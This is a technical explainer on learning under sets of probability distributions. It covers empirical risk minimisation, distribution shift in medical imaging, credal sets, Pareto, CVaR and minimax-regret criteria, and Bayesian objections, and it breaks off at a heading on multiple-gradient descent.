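# Training models against sets of distributions: multi-objective gradient methods, their guarantees and worst-case alternatives

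## Risk, changing data and sets of distributions

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples with known answers so that it can predict the answers for new cases. Its standard theory assumes that the new cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. This assumption often fails in practice, and the people training the model may not know which distribution the new cases will come from. One response is to train the model against a set of candidate distributions. Each distribution gives its own measure of how badly the model does, and an adjustment can lower one measure while raising another, so there may be no single best model.

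### Loss and risk

Take a program that receives a microscope image of lymph-node tissue and predicts whether the image contains tumour. Write $X$ for the image, $Y$ for the correct label and $h$ for the model, so that $h(X)$ is the prediction. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each prediction. The simplest one is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of $h$ under a distribution $P$ is its expected loss when images and labels come from $P$:

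$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(h(X),Y)].$$

With the 0–1 loss, risk is simply the long-run error rate.

Nobody can compute $R_P(h)$ directly, because nobody has $P$ itself, only a sample from it. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which Vladimir Vapnik set out in 1991, puts the average over the $n$ training examples in place of the expectation and picks the model with the lowest average from some class $H$:

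$$\hat h = \arg\min_{h\in H} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

Practitioners usually add a penalty on complicated models, to stop the fit from following accidents of the sample. The recipe comes with a guarantee, which Muandet (2025), in *Imprecise Generalisation*, a seminar talk, gives in its simplest form. Suppose that $H$ contains finitely many models, that losses lie between 0 and $B$, and that $h^*$ is the best model in $H$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

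$$R_P(\hat h)-R_P(h^*) < B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2|H|)+2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Quadrupling the number of examples halves the right-hand side. The bound measures what Muandet calls data uncertainty, which more data reduces. But the guarantee covers only $P$, the distribution that produced the training examples.

### When the place of use differs

The tumour program is a real test case from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying changes of distribution. The tumour dataset contains 455,954 small tissue images from five hospitals. Models trained by ERM on images from three of the hospitals classified 93.2% of new images from those hospitals correctly, but only 70.3% of images from a hospital that had supplied no training images. Earlier work on similar data suggests that the main difference between hospitals is staining, the dyeing of the tissue before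 it goes under the microscope. Koh and colleagues warn that the two accuracies come from different sets of images, and the new hospital's images may simply be harder. Accuracy at the new hospital also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a newer run of the same baseline, with similar results. Accuracy was 96.6% on new images from the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two hospitals held out of training. Accuracy also varied between the held-out hospitals, by more than eleven points.

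ERM can itself produce such a gap. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on images from both sources and from a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A separate neural network could identify whether an image came from NIH or Mount Sinai with more than 99.9% accuracy, partly from the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. A model trained on the pooled data can therefore lower its empirical risk by using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

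To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew cohorts of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two training hospitals. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing). When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set held only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large to be chance. More X-rays from the same two hospitals would not have closed it, because the shortcut would have stayed just as useful.

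Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution in training and the distribution in use, and some shifts are easy to correct. In covariate shift, the mix of images changes but the chance of each label, given the image, stays the same. If the trainer has unlabelled images from the new hospital, and the old hospitals produced every kind of image that the new one does, the trainer can estimate how much more common each kind is in the new hospital, weight the old examples accordingly and go back to ERM. Muandet contrasts this with concept shift, in which the relation between image and label also changes, so unlabelled images are not enough. Reweighting also requires knowing the new hospital at training time, and training against a set of distributions is meant for cases where it is unknown.

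### Domains, risk profiles and credal sets

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, and here each hospital is a domain. With $d$ domains and distributions $P_1,\dots,P_d$, a model $h$ has $d$ risks, $R_i(h)=R_{P_i}(h)$, and its risk profile is the list of these risks. The newer tumour run has the profile (0.034, 0.213, 0.327), with the three training hospitals pooled into one entry.

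Koh and colleagues write both the training and the test distribution as mixtures of domains, $P=\sum_i q_i P_i$, where the weights $q_i$ are non-negative and add up to one. A shift is then a change in the weights, possibly to a domain whose weight in training was zero. Since risk is an expectation, it averages in the same way:

$$R_P(h)=\sum_i q_i R_i(h).$$

A laboratory that received half its slides from each of the two held-out hospitals would see an error rate of 0.27.

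If nobody knows the weights, the natural choice is the set of all such mixtures. This is an example of a credal set, a closed set of probability distributions, any of which may be the true one. Credal sets are usually convex, meaning that every mixture of their members is also a member. Other credal sets contain, for instance, every distribution within some distance of the training data. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) requires the set to be compact and describes it by the range of probabilities it gives each event. An event's lower probability is the smallest that any member gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. For the X-rays, the set of all mixtures of the three sources gives pneumonia a lower probability of 1.0% and an upper probability of 34.2%.

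Choosing equal weights commits us to a pneumonia rate of about 12%, though nothing in the data supports that figure over 3% or 30%. More generally, as Chau and colleagues point out, a single probability cannot distinguish indifference, where the evidence is balanced, from ignorance, where there is no evidence. It also forces anyone who has low confidence that an event will happen to have high confidence that it won't.

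Placing a probability distribution $\mu$ over the candidate distributions does not avoid the difficulty, because the average risk $\int R_P(h)\,d\mu(P)$ is the risk under one averaged distribution. In *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) make a related objection, which they take from the statistician Peter Walley. The objection need not trouble a Bayesian, who wants exactly such an averaged distribution for picking a model, but it matters to someone who thinks the weights in $\mu$ would be guesswork.

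### The partial order over models

Under a single distribution any two models are comparable: the one with the lower risk is better. With a credal set $K$ the rule that Singh and colleagues use is stricter. A model $h$ is at least as good as $h'$ if and only if

$$R_P(h)\le R_P(h')\quad\text{for every } P\in K.$$

If $h$ has lower risk than $h'$ under one member of $K$ and higher risk under another, the two models are incomparable, so the rule gives only a partial order. When $K$ consists of all mixtures of $P_1,\dots,P_d$, we can check the rule by comparing only the $d$ entries of the two risk profiles, because a model that does no worse in each domain does no worse on any mixture of the domains.

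As an example, the table gives the AUC that Zech and colleagues measured for pneumonia networks with three different training sets. A higher AUC is better, so $1-\text{AUC}$, the chance of ranking a pair of images the wrong way round, serves as the risk.

| Source of the training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
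| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

One model dominates another if its risk is no higher on any objective and lower on at least one. Neither the NIH network nor the Mount Sinai network dominates the other, because the NIH network is better on NIH images and the Mount Sinai network is better on the other two sets. The network trained on both sources dominates the Mount Sinai network, because it does better on all three sets. This holds only for the measured values. The margin at Mount Sinai is 0.003, and the confidence intervals overlap at all three sites. The joint network does not dominate the NIH network, because it scores 0.733 on NIH images and the NIH network scores 0.750.

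Risk on a mixture is the weighted average of the risks on its sources, but AUC doesn't average this way, which makes it an imperfect stand-in for risk. On NIH and Mount Sinai images together, the joint network scores 0.931, higher than on either source alone, because the hospital an image came from again helps predict disease in the pooled test. Comparing models site by site therefore doesn't determine how they compare on mixtures under AUC, as it would under an expected loss.

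A model is Pareto optimal if no other available model dominates it. Of these three networks, the NIH one and the joint one are Pareto optimal. When the objectives form a continuum instead of a finite list, the corresponding term is C-Pareto optimal. Pareto optimality is a modest standard, because a model that performs better than every other model at one hospital meets it however badly it performs elsewhere. The criterion removes models that nobody should want, but it typically leaves many that cannot be ranked by their risks alone.

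### Learner and operator

Singh and colleagues ask who should decide how cautious a model should be. They distinguish the learner, who trains the model, from the operator, who uses it. In their example, the learner is an engineer at a software company who has data from hospitals across Europe and is building a model into medical software. The operator is a doctor, and the engineer doesn't know whether a given copy will be used inside or outside Europe. If the engineer guesses that doctors are cautious and trains for the worst case, the model will be less accurate than it could have been for a doctor whose patients closely resemble the European ones. If the engineer trains for the average hospital instead, the model will perform worse for a doctor in an unusual one.

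Consulting the doctor before training is slow and expensive when the engineer and the doctor work for different institutions. It also ties the model to the views of one doctor, who may change their mind or hand the software on to a colleague. Anurag Singh points out in *Imprecise Learning* (2024), his plain-language account of the project, that handing over the training data so that the operator can do the training creates work for the operator and may breach privacy. He compares this to giving a friend cash for their birthday, and compares an engineer fixing the choice in training, without knowing what the operator wants, to buying the present blind. Under the proposal, which lies between these two options, the learner trains a range of models and the operator picks one at the time of use by saying how much risk is acceptable. In the 2024 method that choice is a single number, the level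 of conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which runs from the average over domains to the worst domain.

This argument is much weaker when one organisation trains the model, runs it and knows where it will be used. Singh and colleagues also concede that operators may struggle to quantify their own caution, and that training for a continuum of objectives takes more computation than training for one. The learner is still not neutral, because it draws up the set from which the operator chooses.

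### Origins and order of the work

Imprecise Risk Optimisation (IRO), a method Singh and colleagues published in 2024, combines ideas from four older fields. The credal set comes from imprecise probability, the study of belief that no single distribution captures, through the philosopher Isaac Levi's work in 1980 and Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. Robust optimisation, which Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski treated at book length in 2009, looks for decisions that hold up in the worst case of a set. Multi-objective optimisation takes its notion of optimality from the economist Vilfredo Pareto's writing in the 1890s, and in 2012 Jean-Antoine Désidéri introduced the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for lowering several objectives together. Blanchard, Lee and Scott brought domain generalisation, the problem of applying what a model has learned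 from several domains to an unseen one, into machine learning in 2011. *Credal Learning Theory*, which Caprio, Sultana, Elia and Cuzzolin also published in 2024, derives generalisation bounds for learning under a credal set.

The learner first chooses the set of distributions and the criterion for comparing models. The main computation in training then finds a small change to the model's parameters that lowers every risk at once, first for a finite list of risks and then for infinitely many. When no such change remains, the learner has to determine whether the model is optimal or merely stuck. It then makes sense to train a second model for the worst case alone and compare the two on domains that neither has used.

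## Choosing the set of distributions and the criterion for the best model

A learner who trains against a set of distributions must first choose which distributions to include and how to compare models whose risks differ across them. These choices overlap, because a mild criterion on a large set can amount to the strictest criterion on a smaller set.

### Ways of building the set

When the training data come from several labelled domains, the learner can use the set of all mixtures of those domains, which has no constant to tune. This choice assumes that the data at deployment will be a mixture of the training domains. For the tumour images, the set covers a laboratory that receives slides from several of the training hospitals, but not a new hospital whose stain none of them uses.

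A learner with a single source of data, or with no record of where each example came from, can instead draw a ball around the empirical distribution $\hat P_n$, which puts probability $1/n$ on each of the $n$ training examples. The ball contains every distribution within some radius of $\hat P_n$, and what it covers depends on how the learner measures distance. An f-divergence compares the probabilities themselves:

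$$D_f(P\,\|\,\hat P_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1n\,f(n p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that $P$ gives to example $i$, and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Any distribution that gives probability to an image outside the sample is then infinitely far away, so this ball contains only reweightings of the training examples. It assumes that the place of use produces the same cases in different proportions.

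The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. A Wasserstein ball therefore contains distributions that include images nobody has collected, provided those images lie close to images in the sample. The learner has to define "close". A new stain changes almost every pixel of a slide, so the slide may be far from the sample in pixel distance even though a pathologist would hardly notice the change.

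Both balls need a radius. Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Credal Learning*, object that the radius is hard to tune and that the worst distribution in a ball often drifts away from realistic data into noise. The second objection applies mainly to Wasserstein balls, since reweighting cannot create new images, although it can concentrate weight on mislabelled ones. Data can help to set the radius. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, build a KL ball of label probabilities for each new image, with radius $\log(1/\alpha)/e$. Here $e$ is a weighted count of the training examples that resemble the image, and $\alpha$, which the user still has to choose, is the relative likelihood below which the method discards a candidate distribution. At $\alpha=0.05$, the radius is 0.30 when $e$ is 10 and 0.03 when $e$ is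 100.

Another approach, which Singh and colleagues also count as a choice of credal set, starts from a causal model and includes the distributions that interventions on it would produce. For the chest X-rays, the set might let the link between hospital and pneumonia vary while holding fixed how pneumonia looks in a lung. Such a set can include distributions far from the observed data, but it is reliable only if the learner is right about which mechanisms can change.

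Venkatesh and colleagues propose a structured credal set, which treats the source of the images separately from who labels them. Suppose five hospitals supply slides and three pathologists label them. Drawing an image from hospital $i$ and then a label from pathologist $j$ gives a distribution $P_{ij}$. The credal set consists of all mixtures of these fifteen distributions. If each hospital employed only one of the pathologists during data collection, the ordinary set of mixtures would leave out ten of the hospital-pathologist pairs.

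The construction assumes that a pathologist labels a given image in the same way wherever it comes from. Estimating the risk under $P_{ij}$ also requires labels from pathologist $j$ on images from hospital $i$. Venkatesh and colleagues describe the result as free of tuned robustness parameters, and the set has no radius. But someone must still choose which hospitals and pathologists to include, and including one careless pathologist widens the set just as a larger radius would.

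### Why the extreme points are enough

Risk is linear in the distribution, which is why the risk on a mixture of hospitals was the weighted average of their risks. An extreme point of a convex set is a member that is not a mixture of other members, like a corner of a polygon. If the credal set $K$ has finitely many extreme points $P_1,\dots,P_m$, every member is a mixture of them, and its risk is a weighted average of $R_{P_1}(h),\dots,R_{P_m}(h)$. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so

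$$\max_{P\in K}R_P(h)=\max_{i}R_{P_i}(h).$$

Venkatesh and colleagues prove this for structured sets as a special case of a more general result, that a continuous convex function on such a set reaches its maximum at an extreme point. Minimising the worst risk over infinitely many distributions therefore reduces to minimising the largest of fifteen risks.

We also need to check dominance only at the extreme points, just as comparing risk profiles domain by domain was enough for mixtures of domains. Regret is the gap between a model's risk under $P$ and the lowest risk any model achieves under $P$. That lowest risk is a minimum of linear functions of $P$, so it is concave. Subtracting it from the model's risk, which is linear in $P$, gives a convex function, so the largest regret also occurs at an extreme point.

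None of this helps much with a KL ball, whose curved boundary has infinitely many extreme points, so training against one needs other methods.

### A set that is too narrow

Coloured MNIST is a test designed to mislead a model. The model must classify images of handwritten digits as below five or not, but the labels agree with the digit's shape only 75% of the time. Each digit is coloured red or green. In environment $e$, a red digit has a positive label with probability $e$, so red usually means a negative label in environments 0.1 and 0.2 and a positive label in environment 0.9.

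Singh and colleagues trained models on environments 0.1 and 0.2 and tested them on 0.9. IRO, set to its most cautious level, scored 28.4%. ERM scored 27.9%, and a standard worst-case method scored at most 29.0%. Guessing would score about 50%, and a model trained on grey digits scored 73.5%.

Caution did not help because colour dominates shape on the whole credal set. A classifier that uses only colour has error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training environments, while one that uses only shape has 0.25 in both. In every mixture of these environments, red digits are still positive between 10% and 20% of the time, so the colour classifier's error stays below 0.25. Any criterion on this set that respects dominance, however pessimistic, therefore ranks the colour classifier higher, even though it gets 90% of the test images wrong.

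Singh and colleagues then added a penalty on the variance of the risks across environments, and accuracy rose to 71.4%. To see why such a penalty can help, note that changing $e$ changes only how often colour and label agree. The test distribution therefore lies on the same straight line as the two training distributions, but beyond them: $P_{0.9}=8P_{0.2}-7P_{0.1}$. By linearity,

$$R_{0.9}(h)=R_{0.2}(h)+7\,\bigl(R_{0.2}(h)-R_{0.1}(h)\bigr).$$

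If a model's risk rises between environments 0.1 and 0.2, it rises by a further seven times that amount between 0.2 and 0.9. The variance of two risks depends only on the gap between them, so penalising the variance favours models such as the shape classifier, whose gap is zero.

Most of the gain comes from the penalty, which Krueger and colleagues had proposed in 2021 under the name V-REx. In the same experiment, V-REx alone reached 71.6% when it started from a model already trained by ERM, while IRO with the penalty reached 65.4%. From random starting weights, V-REx reached only 55.2% and IRO with the penalty reached 71.4%. The published formula also doesn't easily explain the result. It multiplies the variance by $\lambda$, which never exceeds 1, but given the error rates above, the penalty would need a weight over 20 for the shape classifier to score better than the colour one. The implementation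 may have scaled the penalty differently, or the course of training may have mattered.

Penalising variance also assumes that a good model has roughly equal risk on every distribution, which the credal set did not assume. This is true of the shape classifier. It would be a poor guide if one hospital had blurrier images than another, since equal risks might then require doing worse on the clear images.

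### A set that is too wide

Adding distributions until nothing can fall outside the set makes worst-case forecasts uninformative. Across the three X-ray sources, the probability of pneumonia ranges from 1.0% to 34.2%. Suppose a forecaster has to state a single probability of pneumonia before seeing the image and is scored by the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. As Löhr and colleagues explain, the best worst-case forecast under this loss is the member of the credal set with the highest entropy, meaning the least predictable one, which here is 34.2%. In Indiana, where 1.0% of the images show pneumonia, this forecast has an expected loss of 0.43, while a forecast of 1.0% would have 0.06. If the set contained every possible probability, the forecast would be 50% whatever the data showed.

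Width also weakens the guarantees. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, and the diameter of a credal set is the largest such distance between two members. Venkatesh and colleagues start from a bound in *Credal Learning Theory*. If $\hat h$ is the ERM model trained on data from one member $P$, and $h^*$ is the best model for $P$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its risk under any other member $Q$ satisfies

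$$R_Q(\hat h)-R_P(h^*)\le \varepsilon(n,\delta)+\mathrm{diam}(K).$$

The first term shrinks as the sample grows, but the diameter does not. A neural network could distinguish NIH images from Mount Sinai images almost perfectly, so the distance between the two sources is close to 1. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound is useless for the X-rays. Real models lose much less accuracy than that between hospitals. The bound is larger because it has to hold for the worst model and the worst pair of distributions.

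A better learning method cannot remove the penalty in general. Venkatesh and colleagues show that for any diameter $\eta$ between 0 and 1, there is a credal set on which every method, however much data it has, has an expected excess error of at least $\eta/2$ for some choice of $P$ and $Q$. For example, if two pathologists disagree on a fraction $\eta$ of the slides, any prediction on those slides that matches one of them contradicts the other, and even a coin flip is wrong half the time. The result shows only that such a credal set exists for each diameter, and other sets of the same diameter may be easier.

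The structured set at least shows where the width comes from. Write $\eta_X$ for the largest distance between two hospitals' images. Write $\eta^*$ for the largest average disagreement between two pathologists at any one hospital, and $\bar\eta$ for their largest disagreement on any single image. Then

$$\max\{\eta_X,\eta^*\}\le\mathrm{diam}(K)\le\eta_X+\min\{\eta^*,(1-\eta_X)\bar\eta\}.$$

With $\eta_X=0.6$, $\eta^*=0.3$ and $\bar\eta=1$, the diameter lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Getting the pathologists to agree would reduce it to 0.6 at best, and reducing it further would require making the images more alike. Disagreement between pathologists also matters only on the kinds of slide that occur. Two pathologists who differ only on a rare kind look almost interchangeable until the model is used at a hospital where that kind is common.

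A wider set of distributions also makes models harder to rank. To count as better than another, a model must do at least as well under every distribution in the set, so adding distributions makes more pairs incomparable. The learner then depends more on the criterion used to choose between incomparable models.

### Criteria for picking a model

The worst-case, or minimax, criterion picks the model with the lowest maximum risk, $\min_h\max_{P\in K}R_P(h)$. It needs no weights on the distributions in $K$, and it guarantees that the risk stays below a known level under each of them. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory from AI alignment research that replaces single probability distributions with credal sets, uses the same rule. The average criterion instead minimises $\frac1d\sum_iR_i(h)$ over the $d$ domains, which is ordinary risk minimisation under their equal mixture.

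CVaR lies between the two. At level $\lambda$ it averages the worst $1-\lambda$ share of the risks. With ten domains and $\lambda=0.8$, that is the mean of the two highest. When the share does not come out as a whole number of domains, the last one counts in part, so at $\lambda=0.75$ the two highest risks have weight 0.4 each and the third highest has 0.2. The dual form of CVaR, which Löhr and colleagues state for general distributions, covers all these cases:

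$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\lambda(R_1,\dots,R_d)=\max_q\Bigl\{\sum_iq_iR_i:\ \sum_iq_i=1,\ 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{d(1-\lambda)}\Bigr\}.$$

CVaR is a worst case over a credal set of domain weights in which no domain gets more than $1/(1-\lambda)$ times its equal share of $1/d$. At $\lambda=0$ the cap is $1/d$, so the weights must be equal. The set grows with $\lambda$ until, at $\lambda=1-1/d$, the cap reaches 1 and all the weight can go on the worst domain.

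There is also a form that avoids searching over weights. For any number $v$ and any allowed weights,

$$\sum_iq_iR_i=v+\sum_iq_i(R_i-v)\le v+\frac{1}{d(1-\lambda)}\sum_i\max(R_i-v,0).$$

The inequality comes from dropping the negative terms and raising the remaining weights to the cap. It becomes an equality when $v$ is the risk at which the adversary runs out of weight to assign. Minimising the right-hand side over $v$ therefore gives CVaR exactly, and a learner can minimise over $v$ and the model together.

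Singh and colleagues apply CVaR to the risks of whole domains. Löhr and colleagues apply it to the losses on individual cases, which changes the best forecast even when the true probabilities are known. In their example, the true probabilities of two classes are 0.8 and 0.2, and losses below 0.5 do not count. The best forecast under the log loss is then about 0.61 and 0.39. Lowering the forecast for the likely class reduces the loss when the unlikely class occurs, and the extra loss on the likely class does not count because it stays below the threshold. Applying CVaR across domains does not distort forecasts within a domain like this, but it also does not help patients whose predictions are poor in a hospital where the average loss is low.

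Minimax regret minimises the largest gap between the model's risk on a domain and the lowest achievable risk on that domain:

$$\min_h\max_i\Bigl[R_i(h)-\min_{h'}R_i(h')\Bigr].$$

Minimizing the largest regret, where regret is a model's risk in a domain minus the lowest achievable risk there, keeps a domain with noisy labels from dominating the choice merely because every model does badly on it. The learner must estimate the lowest achievable risk for each domain, which is hard when a domain has few examples. Adding a model that the criterion doesn't pick can also change which model it does pick. Suppose model A has risks (0.2, 0.4) in two domains and model B has (0.3, 0.2). The largest regrets are 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, so the criterion picks B. Now add model C with risks (0, 0.9). The lowest risk in the first domain falls to 0, which raises B's largest regret to 0.3. A's stays at 0.2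 and C's is 0.7, so the criterion now picks A.

Two further criteria, maximality and E-admissibility, return a set of models instead of a single one. *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities* (Carranza Alarcón and Destercke, 2022) uses them to choose predictions, but they work equally well for choosing models. Maximality discards a model only if one other model has strictly lower risk under every distribution in $K$. E-admissibility keeps a model only if it has the lowest risk under at least one distribution in $K$. No other model can have strictly lower risk under that distribution, so every E-admissible model is also maximal.

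The converse fails, because a model can be maximal without being E-admissible. Suppose three models have risk profiles (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two domains. No rival beats the third model on both domains, so it is maximal. But on any mixture of the domains, the third model has risk 0.6 and one of the first two has risk at most 0.5, so the third is never the best and is not E-admissible. The worst-case criterion still picks it, because it is the only one of the three that avoids a risk of 1. Whether this matters depends on whether the learner wants the best model for the one mixture they believe is true, without knowing which it is, or protection against the worst case.

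Adding mixtures of the distributions to the set can also change which answers are E-admissible, but not which are maximal. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke give four distributions over a pair of yes/no labels. The pair (no, yes) is not the most probable answer under any of the four, so it is not E-admissible, but no other answer is more probable under all four, so it is maximal. An equal mixture of the first and fourth distributions gives every answer probability 1/4, so adding it to the set makes (no, yes) tied for best and therefore E-admissible. Maximality stays the same because a mixture's probabilities are weighted averages, so an answer that is more probable than another under every original distribution is also more probable under every mixture.

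### Two risks and one parameter

A small example shows how far apart the criteria can be. Let a model have a single parameter $\theta$ and let its risks on two domains be

$$R_1(\theta)=\theta^2,\qquad R_2(\theta)=4(\theta-2)^2+1.25.$$

The first domain's risk, $R_1$, is lowest at $\theta=0$. The second's, $R_2$, is lowest at $\theta=2$, where an irreducible risk of 1.25 remains. Between 0 and 2, raising $\theta$ increases $R_1$ and lowers $R_2$, so every value in $[0,2]$ is Pareto optimal. Any value outside that interval has higher risk on both domains than the nearer endpoint. Maximality and E-admissibility also leave exactly $[0,2]$, because each value in the interval is best for some mixture of the domains.

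The average risk is lowest at $\theta=1.6$, where the derivative of $R_1+R_2$, $2\theta+8(\theta-2)$, is zero. The worst-case risk is lowest at $\theta=1.5$, where the two risks are equal, because $R_2$ is higher below that point and falls as $\theta$ rises, while $R_1$ is higher just above it and rises. Minimax regret subtracts the lowest achievable risks, 0 and 1.25, which leaves regrets of $\theta^2$ and $4(\theta-2)^2$. The larger regret is lowest where the two are equal, at $\theta=4/3$.

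| Criterion | $\theta$ | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Average risk | Highest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.6 | 2.56 | 1.89 | 2.23 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Worst case | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Minimax regret | 4/3 | 1.78 | 3.03 | 2.40 | 3.03 | 1.78 |

With two domains, CVaR puts weight $w=1/(2(1-\lambda))$ on the higher risk until $\lambda$ reaches 1/2, and weight 1 after that. Above $\theta=1.5$ the higher risk is $R_1$. Minimising $wR_1+(1-w)R_2$ there gives

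$$\theta(\lambda)=\frac{8(1-2\lambda)}{5-8\lambda},$$

which falls from 1.6 at $\lambda=0$ to 1.5 at $\lambda=1/8$. At 1.5 the two risks change places. Going lower would make $R_2$ the higher risk, with the larger weight, and CVaR would rise again. The optimum therefore stays at 1.5 for every $\lambda$ from 1/8 to 1, and seven eighths of the operator's dial does nothing. With many domains the dial would usually have more to do, but equal steps in $\lambda$ need not produce equal steps in the model.

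The worst-case and minimax regret criteria pick different values of $\theta$ because of the constant 1.25 in $R_2$. If it were 10, perhaps because the second hospital's labels were very noisy, $R_2$ would be the higher risk everywhere in $[0,2]$. Minimax regret would still pick $\theta=4/3$, but the worst-case criterion would pick $\theta=2$, accepting a risk of 4 on the first domain to reduce $R_2$ from 11 to 10.

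Including an unnecessary distribution can increase the risk on a relevant one. Suppose we add to the same example a third domain that no operator will encounter, with risk $R_3(\theta)=(\theta+1)^2$. The worst-case solution moves from 1.5 to about 1.11, which nearly doubles the risk on the second domain, from 2.25 to 4.44. The Pareto optimal interval grows to $[-1,2]$.

### One number or free weights

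Singh and colleagues use CVaR, so the operator chooses one number with a plain meaning instead of setting the weights $q_1,\dots,q_d$ directly. Setting the weights would make every mixture of the domains available, but Singh and colleagues argue that operators may find a long list of weights hard to interpret. Operators may also put more weight on domains that are easy to learn, which Singh and colleagues regard as an inappropriate taste for risk. CVaR never gives an easier domain more weight than a harder one, and it ranges from the average to the worst case as the operator changes the number.

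The first reason is strong when there are dozens of domains. The second is weaker, because an operator may have a good reason to favour an easy domain. In the example, a hospital whose patients all resemble the first domain has zero risk at $\theta=0$, which free weights can produce. CVaR can only produce solutions in $[1.5,1.6]$, where the hospital's risk is at least 2.25. CVaR also cannot produce the minimax-regret solution, $\theta=4/3$, although weights of 2/3 and 1/3 would.

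The restriction arises because CVaR is symmetric across domains. It depends only on the sorted risks, so the profiles (0.1, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1) are equivalent at every $\lambda$. Singh and colleagues define C-Pareto optimality by comparing CVaR values at all levels instead of comparing risks domain by domain. For a single fixed $\theta$ in the example, this reduces the set of undominated models from $[0,2]$ to $[1.5,1.6]$. C-Pareto optimality ranks many pairs of models that the original partial order left unranked, so the learner has already made part of the operator's choice.

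The maximum regret that Singh and colleagues report for their simulated data and for a bike-rental dataset is likewise a maximum over CVaR levels, not domains. In the example, a single model minimises it at $\theta\approx1.51$, well away from 4/3. A low value shows that a model is close to the best for every degree of caution, but not that it is close to the best in every hospital. For coloured MNIST, they instead define regret as the largest gap, over the test environments, between a model's accuracy and that of the best classifier for that environment.

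Someone who knows roughly how cautious to be, but not which domain the next patients will resemble, loses little by using CVaR. An operator with local knowledge has to translate it into a level of risk aversion, $\lambda$, and Singh and colleagues concede that it is still unclear which $\lambda$ suits a specific domain.

### Priors over the operator's choice

The learner doesn't know which $\lambda$ the operator will pick. Earlier work commonly draws $\lambda$ from a fixed distribution $Q$, often uniform, during training and minimises the average objective. Singh and colleagues reject this, arguing, as Walley did, that a uniform distribution does not express ignorance neutrally, because it is a precise judgement that all levels are equally likely. With a fixed $Q$, the learner would again be training for one exact objective.

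The two-risk example supports them on the narrower point. If a single $\theta$ has to serve all levels and $\lambda$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, the average weight on the higher risk is $\frac12+\frac12\ln2\approx0.85$. Any weight above 4/7 leads to the worst-case solution, $\theta=1.5$, so the uniform prior does too. A prior that is uniform over the cap on the weights would also differ from one that is uniform over $\lambda$.

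The choice of $Q$ matters less when the model can adjust to $\lambda$. Singh and colleagues train an augmented model, which takes $\lambda$ as an extra input. They prove that if such a model can be optimal at every level, minimising the average under $Q$ makes it optimal wherever $Q$ has positive density. The prior $Q$ then affects only models that are too small, or too briefly trained, to do well at all levels. Real models are often like that, so the dispute remains.

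A hierarchical Bayesian, who puts probabilities on unknown probabilities, would answer that a prior need not be neutral. It is a provisional view, and how much it changes with evidence shows how strongly it is held. For example, two people might both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, one because they know nothing about it and the other because they have tested it at length. A uniform prior on the coin's bias represents the first person's view, and a Beta(100, 100) prior, which is tightly concentrated around one half, represents the second's. After ten heads in a row, the first expects heads with probability 0.92 and the second with 0.52. The hierarchical model therefore distinguishes ignorance from balanced evidence, which a single probability cannot do. A company that could see how doctors set $\lambda$ could update its prior in the same way.

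This reply works best when such evidence arrives before training. For the first release, the company has no doctors to observe, so the average objective depends only on the prior. Two companies with equally defensible priors may therefore ship different models.

The Bayesian also argues that weights are unavoidable, because every $\theta$ in $[0,2]$ is optimal for some weights on the two domains. The worst-case solution, $\theta=1.5$, is optimal for weights of 4/7 and 3/7, so a learner who picks it behaves as if those weights were their beliefs. The argument also applies to IRO, which uses the current gradients to select a distribution over $\lambda$ at each training step.

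Defenders of credal sets can accept the arithmetic but deny that the weights represent a belief. Raising the constant in $R_2$ from 1.25 to 10 moves the worst-case solution to $\theta=2$, which corresponds to a weight of zero on the first domain. This change provides no information about where the model will be used, so a belief about that would have stayed the same.

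## Finding a step that lowers several risks at once

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how the risk changes with each parameter and moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers it. When a network is trained on a set of domains, each domain has its own risk, and a direction that lowers one may raise another. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds a direction that lowers all of them, and stops when there is none.

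### Two statements of the problem

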